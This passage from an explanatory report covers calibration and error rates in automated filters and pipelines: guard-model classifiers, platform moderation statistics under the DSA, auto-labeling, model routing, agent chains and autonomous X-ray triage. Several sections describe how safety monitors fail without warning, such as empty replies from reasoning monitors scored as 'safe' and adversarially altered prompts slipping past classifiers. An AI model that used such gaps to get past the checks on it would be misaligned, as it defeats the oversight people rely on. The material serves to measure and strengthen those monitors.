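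Llama-Guard's worst calibration error, 68.1 points, came on a set of harmful requests. If the whole error was overconfidence, the model labeled at least 68 percent of those requests as safe. Llama-Guard3's error on the same set was 8.8 points, so a newer version can greatly reduce an error this large. But Llama-Guard3 did worse than the original on three of the other six sets of requests.

A good score for finding harm didn't guarantee good calibration. On requests that attackers had rewritten to get around safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 percent, which means both precision and recall were high, but its calibration error was 34.9 points.

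The guard models' calibration also depended on which model wrote the answer. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5 points on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4 on answers from a model called Solar. A company that replaces its chatbot but keeps its guard model may therefore need to set the threshold again.

### Failures that produce no warning

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues of classifiers that work from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Small changes in the embeddings made accuracy collapse while confidence stayed high. Nothing in the filter's output reveals this problem, and the correct labels that would reveal it usually arrive late or never once the filter is in use.

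Leong tested a monitor that looks for changes in the scores themselves. It compares the most recent scores, 100 at a time in one setting, with a fixed set of earlier ones:

1. For every possible score, calculate the share of recent scores at or below it, and the same share for the earlier scores.
2. Find the largest difference between the two shares.
3. Raise an alarm if this difference is above a limit set on data without a change.

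In 86.8 percent of runs across four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after about 40 items on average. However, the earlier scores came from harmless prompts, and the changed data were mostly harmful ones. The monitor may have responded only to the increase in harmful prompts, and Leong warns that the test doesn't measure whether the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy.

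The false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong first recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. Ordinary variation in what users write can change the scores as much as a real problem does. A team that keeps investigating false alarms may raise the alarm threshold or stop investigating alarms, and then miss a real change.

Leong found that reasoning models used as monitors can fail for a reason unrelated to their judgment. Their hidden reasoning counts toward the limit on output length, and if it uses up the whole limit, the reply is empty. The software that reads the reply may then fill in a default score, which looks the same as a real one.

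With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. For o3, half of the replies were valid at 46 tokens when the input was harmless. When the input was harmful and altered to evade detection, it took 117 tokens. At a limit of 80 tokens, o3 would therefore return a score for most of the harmless inputs but for fewer than half of the harmful ones, and a quick test on harmless text would suggest that the monitor was working. (The harmful inputs also differed in length and wording, so Leong can't say which of these used up the extra tokens.)

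If an empty reply gets a default score that means "safe", the error rate among passed items would barely show the failure. Suppose that in the million-post example, empty replies cause the filter to pass another 40 of the 1,000 harmful posts. Recall drops from 80 to 76 percent, while the error rate of the "safe" verdicts rises only from 0.020 to 0.024 percent. Leong advises counting an empty reply as a failure of the monitor, which is easy because the software only has to check whether a score is there.

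Deliberate evasion lowers recall further, because people who want to get past a filter look for what it misses. Recall measured on ordinary harmful posts therefore probably overstates recall on posts written to evade the filter. In one of Leong's tests, 12 of the 49 inputs that had evaded one classifier also evaded a second.

Monitors can also use a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

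### What TikTok's 97.6 percent measures

Online platforms run some of the largest automated filters. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online service providers to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Jia (2023) objected that the law's word "accuracy" is too vague. Its literal meaning, correct decisions divided by all decisions, is unsuitable when violations are rare, and the law doesn't specify which data to use or how to judge whether a decision is correct. Jia argued for reading the word as precision and recall.

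TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. According to Social Media Today, the company reported that automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, and that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". Taken at face value, these figures imply

112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

wrong removals in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. Whether that estimate is any good depends on who confirmed the decisions and how. If staff judged a random sample of removals afresh, 97.6 percent is a real estimate of precision. If it is the share of decisions that nobody overturned, it leaves out every mistake that nobody challenged.

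TikTok's early reports counted overturned automated decisions as errors. *DSA Transparency report September 2023* (2023) counted videos and ads that the company had removed automatically and reinstated after an appeal, and reported an error rate of about 6 percent. *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* counted any automated removal or restriction that was later overturned, and reported a rate of 1.4 percent, ranging from 0.4 percent in Slovakia to 2.8 percent in Greece.

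The wider definition could explain the whole improvement. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok removed about 13 million items from users and advertisers and restricted access to about 61 million more. It restored 945,095 items or livestreaming rights, which is 7.3 percent of the removals but only 1.3 percent of all the actions. TikTok cautions against comparing these counts directly, because some of the restorations concern decisions from the previous quarter. The counts also include decisions by human moderators. Even so, the two percentages are close to the two published error rates.

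TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a company statement about the first half of 2025, reports 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2 percent. In the next report, removals rose to 112 million and accuracy fell to 91.8 percent. Removals rose partly because TikTok counted comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The steep fall in accuracy probably also reflects a new method of calculation.

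If the 97.6 percent still counts only overturned decisions as errors, 2.5 million is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. TikTok's worldwide figures suggest a higher rate, about twice the 2.4 percent. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million removed videos and 8.4 million reinstated ones for the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8 percent. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives numbers for the quarter before that work out to 4.4 percent. These figures include removals made by people and removals outside the EU, so they don't contradict the 2.4 percent.

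The number of wrong decisions also depends on what counts as an action. TikTok's EU report lists about 259 million actions under the company's own rules in the second half of 2025, more than twice the number of removals. Many of the others were probably restrictions, such as keeping a video out of recommendations. In the records TikTok sent to the EU's public database, about 91 percent of actions were automated. If the same share applies to all 259 million, and 2.4 percent of the automated actions were wrong, there would be about 5.6 million wrong decisions.

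TikTok has since automated a slightly larger share of its removals. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million items, 94.1 percent of them automatically, Social Media Today reported. The company had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

### Eight platforms, eight sets of data

Since July 2025, the EU has required large platforms to report in a common format that includes accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results from eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025.

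These three numbers are enough to work out what kind of data a platform used. If *A* is accuracy, *P* precision, *R* recall and *b* the share of violating items in the data, then

1 − A = b × (1 − R + R × (1 ÷ P − 1)).

The left side is the share of all decisions that are wrong. In the brackets, 1 − R is the number of misses per violating item, and the rest is the number of false flags. The last column of the table gives the resulting *b*.

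| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violating share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
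| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

YouTube's figures are an extreme version of the million-post example. Violating items made up about 1.1 percent of the data, and the filter's recall, the share of those items it caught, was 0.15 percent. About 98.9 percent of the items it passed were therefore fine, but a filter that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. YouTube's automated systems probably don't miss nearly every violation, since the company reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. The low figure may result from an unusual definition of recall. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96 percent.

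Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 percent, although its filters missed nearly half of the violating content in the data. Its recall was 52 percent and TikTok's was 93.8 percent, but the two companies almost certainly measured different things.

About 96 percent of the items behind TikTok's figures broke its rules, but TikTok removes only about 0.5 percent of uploaded videos worldwide. TikTok's recall also exactly equals the share of violating content that its automated systems handled. The most likely explanation is that TikTok counted only content it eventually acted on. Recall would then be the share of this content that software caught before a person did, and content that nobody noticed would not count as missed.

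The accuracy figure fits this explanation. If the data contain no items that the filter correctly passed, a precision of 97.6 percent and a recall of 93.8 percent give an accuracy of 91.7 percent. TikTok reported 91.8 percent, and rounding can explain the difference.

Recall measured only against known cases can be high even when much of the harm gets through. Suppose that in the million-post example, moderators find 50 of the 200 harmful posts that the filter missed, and nobody finds the other 150. The filter caught 800 of the 850 known cases, so its recall would appear to be 94 percent when it is actually 80 percent.

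Snapchat reported a precision of 94 percent, a recall of 95 percent and an accuracy of 84 percent. These figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because with that precision and recall, accuracy can't be lower than about 90 percent. The company may have averaged the figures over countries or systems in different ways.

The common format was also supposed to show each filter's performance in all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered only seven languages. A filter with an overall precision of 97 percent can be much less precise in a language with few users.

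The new reports should at least make it easier to check platforms against their own records. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the reports' categories now match those in the public database of moderation decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found large differences between platforms' reports and the database. YouTube reported 30 million actions against user content under its own rules, but the database contained 170,000.

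### Why appeals cannot give the error rate

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This does not mean that 30 percent of all decisions were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. If *e* is the true error rate, *w* the share of wrong decisions that users appeal and *c* the share of correct ones, then

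share reversed = e × w ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × c).

Assuming that every appeal reaches the right result, the Commission's 30 percent reversal rate is compatible with a range of error rates. If users appeal wrong and correct decisions equally often, 30 percent of all decisions were wrong. If they appeal wrong decisions five times as often as correct ones, the error rate is about 8 percent, and at twenty times as often it is about 2 percent.

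Platforms do not always decide appeals correctly either. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. People who go to an outside body probably have unusually strong cases, so this percentage is an even worse estimate of the error rate for ordinary decisions.

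Appeals are even less informative about recall, since nobody appeals when a platform wrongly leaves their own post up. People who reported a post can appeal if the platform keeps it. TikTok received 221,090 such appeals in the last quarter of 2023 and took down 12,976 items as a result, about 6 per 100 appeals. It restored about 59 items per 100 appeals by uploaders. The difference could mean that TikTok rarely misses harm that users report, or that it is reluctant to reverse its decisions on reports. Neither number covers harmful posts that nobody reported.

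In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute uses Meta's action against nudity and sexual content as an example of what outsiders can learn from appeals. In late 2024, the number of actions roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Meta was evidently making more mistakes that users could prove, but the figures don't show whether the share of wrong removals had gone up or by how much.

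### The case for precision and recall, and the platforms' reply

Davy argues that platforms should publish precision and recall based on human judgment of sampled content. Precision measures how much legitimate speech a platform removes, and recall how well it protects users from harm. Counts of removals and appeals don't measure either one. Platforms can draw the samples themselves because they can see everything on their services. Davy says Google and Facebook already use such measures internally.

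Experts commissioned by Facebook made the same request in 2019. They asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions, and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, and six years later it had not published them.

Rules about harassment or nudity leave at least as much room for disagreement as the distinction between letters and memos did for Larson and Leach. A platform can't support a claim of 99 percent precision if trained reviewers disagree about 3 percent of its removals.

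The platform could publish precision as a range. If reviewers of 1,000 removals find 950 clearly right, 20 clearly wrong and 30 debatable, precision is between 95 and 98 percent. That is more informative than a reversal rate that is consistent with error rates from 2 to 30 percent.

Facebook's objection is stronger for recall. In the million-post example, the filter passes 998,201 posts, of which 200 are clearly harmful. If 0.1 percent of the passed posts are borderline, that is about 1,000 posts, five times the number of clear misses. Counting them all as harmful lowers recall from 80 percent to 40 percent. A single recall figure would therefore depend mostly on the reviewers' instructions for borderline posts, so a platform would have to publish those instructions too, and report clear and borderline misses separately.

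## What do confident errors do in pipelines that act without review?

In a pipeline without review, the damage from a confident error depends on where the output goes next, which may be a training set, a user or another automated step.

### Automatic labeling

Threshold-based auto-labeling is a cheap way to build training data. People label some of the items, and a model labels those it is sure of. Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth is a commercial example. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, describe the usual procedure:

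1. Have people label a random batch of items for training and a separate random sample, the validation data, for checking.
2. Train a model on the training batch.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the error rate among the validation items above it and add a margin for sampling error. Ignore thresholds with too few validation items above them.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which this total is within the error limit. Keep the model's labels for all items above it, and remove those items from the pool, along with the validation items above the threshold.
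5. Have people label another batch from the remaining items, add it to the training data, and return to step 2.

Even a poor model can label a lot of data accurately this way. In one demonstration, the model had to label points on two rings, one inside the other, but could only separate them with a straight line. The best such line is wrong on half the points. But a line can cut off a slice of the outer ring that contains no inner points, and later rounds can work on the remaining points. The procedure labeled nearly all the points while keeping errors within a 1 percent limit.

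The main burden is collecting validation data. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that a validation sample proportional to 1/ε² in each round is enough to keep the true error from exceeding the error measured on the sample by more than about ε. For ε = 5 percent, 1/ε² is 400, and for 1 percent it is 10,000. The proof leaves out constant factors, so these are not recommended sample sizes, but tightening the limit from 5 to 1 percent multiplies the requirement by 25. The 299 error-free checks that establish a rate below 1 percent are far fewer because they test a single threshold fixed in advance, while the proof covers thresholds chosen from the data and gives a sufficient sample size that may be larger than necessary.

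A follow-up, *Pearls from Pebbles* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), shows how the procedure can exceed its error limit. A small network that was right on 55 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs labeled new ones in a single round with an error limit of 5 percent. Using class probability as the confidence score, it labeled 2.9 percent of the photographs and got 10 percent of those wrong. Temperature scaling raised coverage to 4.9 percent and the error rate to 14 percent. With a scoring function trained for auto-labeling, the network labeled 50 percent of the photographs and got 3.4 percent of those wrong.

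Too little validation data probably explains part of the failure. The validation set had 1,000 photographs, and at 2.9 percent coverage only about 29 of them would be above the threshold, but establishing an error rate below 5 percent takes 59 checks without an error.

In this procedure, the model never trains on its own labels, so it doesn't reinforce its confident errors. But the finished data set mixes human and machine labels, and other developers will train on it, possibly for many years.

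When a later model is trained on these outputs, the effect of the errors depends on how they are spread. Suppose a model labels 100,000 scanned pages and gets 1,000 wrong. If the errors are scattered evenly, each kind of page has 99 correct labels for every wrong one, and the new model will mostly learn the right answer. If instead the 1,000 errors are every invoice from one supplier, all labeled as letters, the new model learns the mistake, and training pushes its class probability for "letter" toward 1 on those invoices.

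The error limit allows this, since 1,000 errors in 100,000 labels is exactly 1 percent. Testing the new model on machine-labeled pages would not reveal the problem, because the model's wrong answers would match the wrong labels, as they did for the "image not available" pages in RVL-CDIP.

### Routing between a small and a large model

Large language models are expensive to run, so some services let a small model answer first and pass a question to a larger one only when the small model's confidence is low. If the small model keeps a share *k* of the questions,

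total error rate = k × (small model's error rate on the questions it keeps) + (1 − k) × (larger model's error rate on the rest).

Suppose the small model answers 80 percent of the questions and gets 5 percent of those wrong, while the larger model gets 10 percent of the rest wrong. The total error rate is 6 percent. Replacing the larger model with a perfect one would lower that rate only to 4 percent, because the perfect model never receives the questions the small model confidently got wrong.

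In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), Hossen, Rahman and colleagues tested routing a small model's low-confidence questions to a larger model in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They paired small and larger models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and collected 42,288 multiple-choice answers. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. They sent the half of the questions with the lowest confidence to the larger model and compared the result with sending a random half.

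The table gives the range over the three families.

| Task | Small model right | Larger model right | Gain over random routing | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37–49% | 63–74% | 1.4 to 4.7 points | 21–28% |
| Topic classification | 54–75% | 83–86% | 2.5 to 5.6 points | 11–12% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 15–21% | 24–29% | −1.0 to 1.1 points | 64–67% |

Confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones on reading and topic questions, but on reasoning questions it did hardly better than chance. In the most confident fifth of reasoning answers, 63 percent of Qwen3's were wrong, as were 77 percent of Gemma 3's and 86 percent of Llama 3.2's. Llama's most confident answers were wrong about as often as its answers overall.

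Passing those confident errors to the larger model would have corrected only 16 to 22 percent of them. Routing helps only when the small model is wrong and the larger one is right, and a confidence score measures at most the first. On the reasoning questions, a router that knew in advance which answers the larger model would correct could have reached 33 to 36 percent accuracy by sending on half of the questions, compared with 20 to 25 percent for routing by confidence.

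With a single threshold, the share of questions sent to the larger model also varied by language. On reading comprehension, Qwen3's router had a gap of 30 percentage points between languages. Across all tasks and families, 44 percent of English questions went to the larger model, below the target of 50 percent. Sending an equal share from each language raised English accuracy from 61.1 to 62.5 percent and lowered accuracy in the other languages by about half a point or less.

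These models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters, and most of the reasoning questions were too hard for even the larger ones. The top fifth of answers by confidence is also a much broader group than answers given with 99 percent confidence. A service that routes between two strong models may do much better, but good results on reading comprehension would not show that it does better on reasoning.

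### Chains of steps

An AI agent that books a trip or fixes a program works in steps, and each step uses the output of earlier ones. If every step is right 99 percent of the time, the chance that 20 steps are all right is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

If each step in a 20-step pipeline has a 95 percent chance of success and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Raising that to 99 percent requires an error rate of about 0.05 percent per step.

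Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently. If errors cluster in the same runs, more runs are free of errors. Suppose the agent gets every step wrong on 1 percent of tasks and every step right on the rest. Each step is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but 99 percent of runs are entirely right. At the other extreme, no run contains more than one error, so 20 steps with a 1 percent error rate produce errors in 20 percent of runs. The share of error-free runs must therefore lie between 80 and 99 percent, and the 82 percent from assuming independence is close to the worst case. At 95 percent accuracy per step, the range is 0 to 95 percent, which is too wide to be of much use.

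The calculation also assumes that any error ruins the run, but a check can catch an error in time to fix it. Suppose a check after each step catches 90 percent of errors, and the agent then repeats the step correctly. The error rate per step drops to 0.1 percent, and about 98 percent of runs succeed. But if half of the errors are self-consistent and the check misses all of those while catching 90 percent of the rest, the error rate per step is 0.55 percent and only about 90 percent of runs succeed.

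Checks also interrupt runs with no errors. A check that is applied at every step and wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct outputs will stop about a third of these runs at least once if they have 20 steps (1 − 0.98^20).

An agent can fix some errors when they show up later, as when a program fails to run, but it can't undo others, such as a payment or a deleted file. If 17 of the 20 steps are recoverable and the agent always notices and repairs its mistakes there, the chance that the whole task succeeds depends only on the three irreversible steps and is 0.99^3, or about 97 percent. Human review is therefore most useful just before an irreversible step. Real agents recover less reliably than this example assumes, partly because a wrong output gives the next step an input unlike those it was tested on.

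### Chest X-rays that no radiologist would need to read

Medicine provides some of the best measurements of near-certain outputs that could skip human review. In September 2026, the German company Vara received European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The company Oxipit already had a European certificate for autonomous reports on chest X-rays without abnormalities. Such reports are still illegal in the UK because a human must sign off each one (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

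The largest test under everyday conditions ran in Moscow from May to September 2024. Three AI products sorted 575,549 preventive chest examinations into "normal" and "not normal", and only the second group would need a radiologist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, 2025) reports that the products classed 54.8 percent as normal and made clinically significant errors in 0.05 percent of cases, based on expert review. Vasilev says the rules must change before such systems can work autonomously, so this was a trial of the method.

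The 0.05 percent is a share of all examinations, including those that a radiologist would read anyway. The counts behind it appear in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025). Experts found 411 misses, 290 of them clinically significant, among the 315,491 examinations sorted as normal. The error rate among examinations that would skip review is therefore

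290 ÷ 315,491 ≈ 0.092 percent,

or 0.13 percent with the less important misses included. This is well below 1 percent, but the products' settings had been chosen to miss nothing at all, with a measured sensitivity of 100 percent.

Most of the clinically significant misses were infiltrates, which can indicate pneumonia or tuberculosis (188 cases), or small dense spots (78). In one of the less subtle cases, the software found nothing in the image of a 28-year-old patient who had a fever, a productive cough and a shadow 103 millimetres across in the right lung. In 198 of the 290 cases, the patient's history or earlier images contained information that might have prevented the miss, but the software had only the current image.

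A second AI product caught 130 of the 411 misses in *The Feasibility of Double Automated Reading of Chest Radiographic Screening Results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026). One of the two products used for this second reading repeated all 53 errors it received.

A newer trial ran for a year at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites in the UK. It was a silent trial, in which the AI worked in the background without affecting care. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) report that the software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, with 31 clinically significant misses. They too give the miss rate as 0.05 percent of all X-rays. Among the X-rays the software classified as normal, it was 0.25 percent, nearly three times the Moscow rate.

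*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 11 studies, with some counts reconstructed from published percentages. The table shows four of these studies and the NHS trial. A blank cell means no comparable figure exists.

| Setting | X-rays | "Normal" results | Wrong among these | Abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
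| Moscow check-ups | 575,549 | 315,491 | 0.13% | |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 936,252 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Indian health system | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 | 0.10% | 33% |
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 130 | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Five NHS sites | 63,083 | 12,422 | 0.25% (significant misses only) | |

The base rate explains much of the contrast between the Indian and Danish systems. Only 0.3 percent of the Indian X-rays were abnormal, compared with 72 percent of the Danish ones, which came from hospital patients. The review rates the Danish, Indian and UAE studies as having a high risk of bias.

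The review gives a sensitivity of 99.9 percent for Moscow, which assumes that every examination outside the "normal" group was abnormal. That assumption can't be right, because the software was tuned to flag anything doubtful. If only 1 percent of the examinations were really abnormal, which is the low end of the range the review cites, the 411 misses would be 7 percent of the abnormal ones.

### How often radiologists miss something

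The Danish study compared the software with the hospitals' own reports on the same X-rays. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the AI detected 99.1 percent of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, missing 10, while the radiologists' reports detected 72.3 percent, missing about 305. On the 617 X-rays with critical findings, the AI missed about one and the reports missed about 40.

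The software achieved this by flagging almost every X-ray. It classified only 120 of the 429 normal ones as normal, so it would have saved radiologists little work.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' finished reports. The hospitals confirmed 35 clinically relevant missed findings, or 0.14 percent of all X-rays. This is a minimum, because it excludes findings the software also missed. It is nearly three times the 0.05 percent in the Moscow and NHS trials, but the radiologists read both difficult and easy X-rays, and the studies define a relevant miss differently. The evidence suggests that the best systems miss no more than radiologists do on the X-rays the systems would clear. A direct test would need radiologists and software to read the same "normal" group, and a more reliable method, such as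 CT scans, to check their readings.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

An automated action is worth taking when its expected cost is lower than the cost of a review. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, the system should act when

p × cost of an error < cost of a review,

which is the same as

p < cost of a review ÷ cost of an error.

A 1 percent error rate is probably acceptable for Microsoft's automatic isolation of laptops. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $300 in lost work and having an analyst look first costs $20, the system should act without review whenever the chance of error is below 6.7 percent. At 1 percent, acting without review has an expected cost of $3. Waiting for the analyst would also give a real attacker more time, and the company can reconnect a laptop if the system was wrong.

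A 1 percent error rate is too high for chest X-rays under almost any plausible costs. Suppose a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a clinically significant miss costs $5,000 on average. Skipping the reading then saves money only if the error rate is below 0.2 percent. A 1 percent rate would cost $50 per X-ray to save $10, and in Moscow it would have meant about 3,150 misses. The measured rate of 0.092 percent would cost $4.60 per X-ray, so skipping the reading would save money. It would lose money if the average miss cost more than about $10,900.

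The rule so far assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer would be wrong with probability *r*, review only lowers the probability of an error from *p* to *r*, and the system should act without review when (*p* − *r*) × the cost of an error is below the cost of a review. If radiologists would also miss a quarter of the findings that the Moscow software missed, the break-even cost of a miss rises from $10,900 to about $14,500.

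A common mistake is to apply the rule to the average error rate above the threshold, because that average can hide outputs just above the threshold that are not worth accepting. In the test of handwritten Chinese characters by He and colleagues, 0.16 percent of answers with confidence of 0.99 or more differed from the label. If a review costs 10 cents and an error costs $30, the highest acceptable error rate is 0.33 percent, and a threshold of 0.99 seems fine. But between 0.99 and 0.999 the error rate was 0.60 percent, an expected cost of 18 cents per character. A threshold of 0.999 is better because sending the 137,791 characters in that range to review would cost about $13,800 and avoid about $24,700 in errors.

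The cost of an error also has to include its effects later in the pipeline. A wrong label may cost a few cents to correct today and far more after several models have trained on it. The rule also assumes that a hundred errors cost a hundred times as much as one. If a faulty update made the security software isolate every laptop in a hospital at the same time, the damage would be much greater than $300 per laptop.

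## Which safeguards lower the error rate among accepted outputs?

A safeguard lowers the error rate among accepted outputs only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones. Suppose 5 percent of accepted outputs are wrong. A check that rejects half of the wrong outputs and half of the right ones leaves the error rate at 5 percent and halves the number of accepted outputs. A check that rejects 90 percent of the wrong outputs and 10 percent of the right ones lowers the error rate to about 0.6 percent.

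### Recalibration

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number *T*, is the cheapest repair. Its limits are easier to see when the formula uses the gap between the highest logit and each of the others:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + sum over the other labels of e^(−gap ÷ T)).

With two labels, temperature scaling can't change how outputs rank by confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two labels' scores. Liang and colleagues show that scaling can change the ranking when there are more labels. Suppose a classifier has ten labels. In output A, one label scores 5 below the top label and the rest score far lower. In output B, the other nine labels all score 8 below the top label. At *T* = 1, A has a confidence of 0.993 and B has 0.997. At *T* = 2, A has 0.92 and B has 0.86, so A now ranks higher, though the new order isn't necessarily better.

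If a wrong output and a right one have the same gaps between their logits, temperature scaling gives them the same confidence at every *T*. It can lower both below the threshold, but it can't reject only the wrong one.

Liang and colleagues suggest using the gap between the two highest logits as the confidence score, without applying the softmax. They tested this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs mixed with about 17,000 photographs of things outside the classifier's 1,000 labels. The classifier got about a third of the mixture wrong, including all the photographs that none of its labels fit. With class probability and most of the other scores they tried, the error rate climbed back to almost a third among the most confident outputs, but with the gap score it kept falling as the threshold rose. This advantage disappeared in a simulation where the data had changed so much that the classifier hardly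 worked.

Another option is to train a second network to reject cases where the model's confidence is unreliable. *Calibrated Selective Classification* does this using copies of the training data altered in many ways. This cut a summary measure of calibration error by 18 to 25 percent compared with simpler rules, such as rejecting low-confidence cases. But the second network is trained to select cases with accurate probabilities, so it may accept a patient with a true cancer risk of 30 percent if the model's estimate is also 30 percent. It is also not guaranteed to work on kinds of changes that were absent from its training data.

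### Thresholds with a guarantee

A team can choose a threshold so that the error rate above it is very probably below a limit. For a limit of 1 percent and five candidate thresholds, the procedure is:

1. Choose the candidates before looking at any labels.
2. Draw a random sample of labeled cases that played no part in training or tuning the model.
3. For each candidate, count the cases above it and the errors among them, and calculate the exact binomial upper limit at 99 percent confidence.
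4. Use the lowest threshold whose upper limit is below 1 percent.

Each upper limit has at most a 1 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the five is too low is at most 5 percent. The table shows an invented sample.

| Threshold | Cases above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.76% |
| 0.995 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.84% |
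| 0.99 | 1,500 | 5 | 0.33% | 0.87% |
| 0.98 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.60% | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 2,800 | 40 | 1.4% | 2.0% |

The team would choose a threshold of 0.99. The observed error rate at 0.98 is also below 1 percent, but 2,000 cases are too few to establish that the true rate is. Most of Brom's thresholds missed their target because they were chosen by observed error rates alone.

The guarantee requires the labeled cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined cases is equally likely. This holds for independent random draws from one unchanging source. It usually fails when the labeled cases are last year's invoices and the new ones are this year's, because suppliers and layouts change.

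The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of cases shifts, because the upper limit on the error rate applies only to the old mix. For example, if the base rate falls, the error rate above the threshold can rise far past the limit even though the threshold hasn't changed.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction also relies on exchangeability, but it controls a different error rate. Epstein and colleagues used it to widen numerical ranges. For a classifier, it produces a set of labels that should contain the right one, say, 99 percent of the time. Leong describes the usual steps:

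1. For each labeled case, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label.
2. Sort these numbers and find the value that about 99 percent of them do not exceed.
3. For a new case, put every label into the set whose own number does not exceed that value.
4. Act only if the set contains exactly one label, and send the case to a person otherwise.

The 99 percent guarantee applies to all sets, including those that go to a person. Suppose 1,000 cases produce 990 sets with the right label and 10 without it. If only 200 sets contain a single label and are therefore accepted, and all 10 misses are among them, 5 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong, even though 99 percent of all sets contain the right label. A team that wants to limit errors among accepted outputs should set a limit on that error rate directly, as in the threshold procedure.

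#### Weighted versions

Weighting the labeled cases can restore the guarantee after some shifts in the data. Each old case gets a weight equal to how common that kind of input is in the new data divided by how common it is in the old data. This works if the right answer for a given input hasn't changed, the old data contain examples of every kind of input in the new data, and the weights are accurate.

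Leong tested weighting on four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless, aiming for sets that contain the right label 90 percent of the time. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the unweighted sets contained the right label only 17.5 to 39.5 percent of the time. Weighting raised this from 39.5 to 78.5 percent for one classifier and by at most 1.5 percentage points for the other three. The test went beyond what the method allows for, because all the old cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

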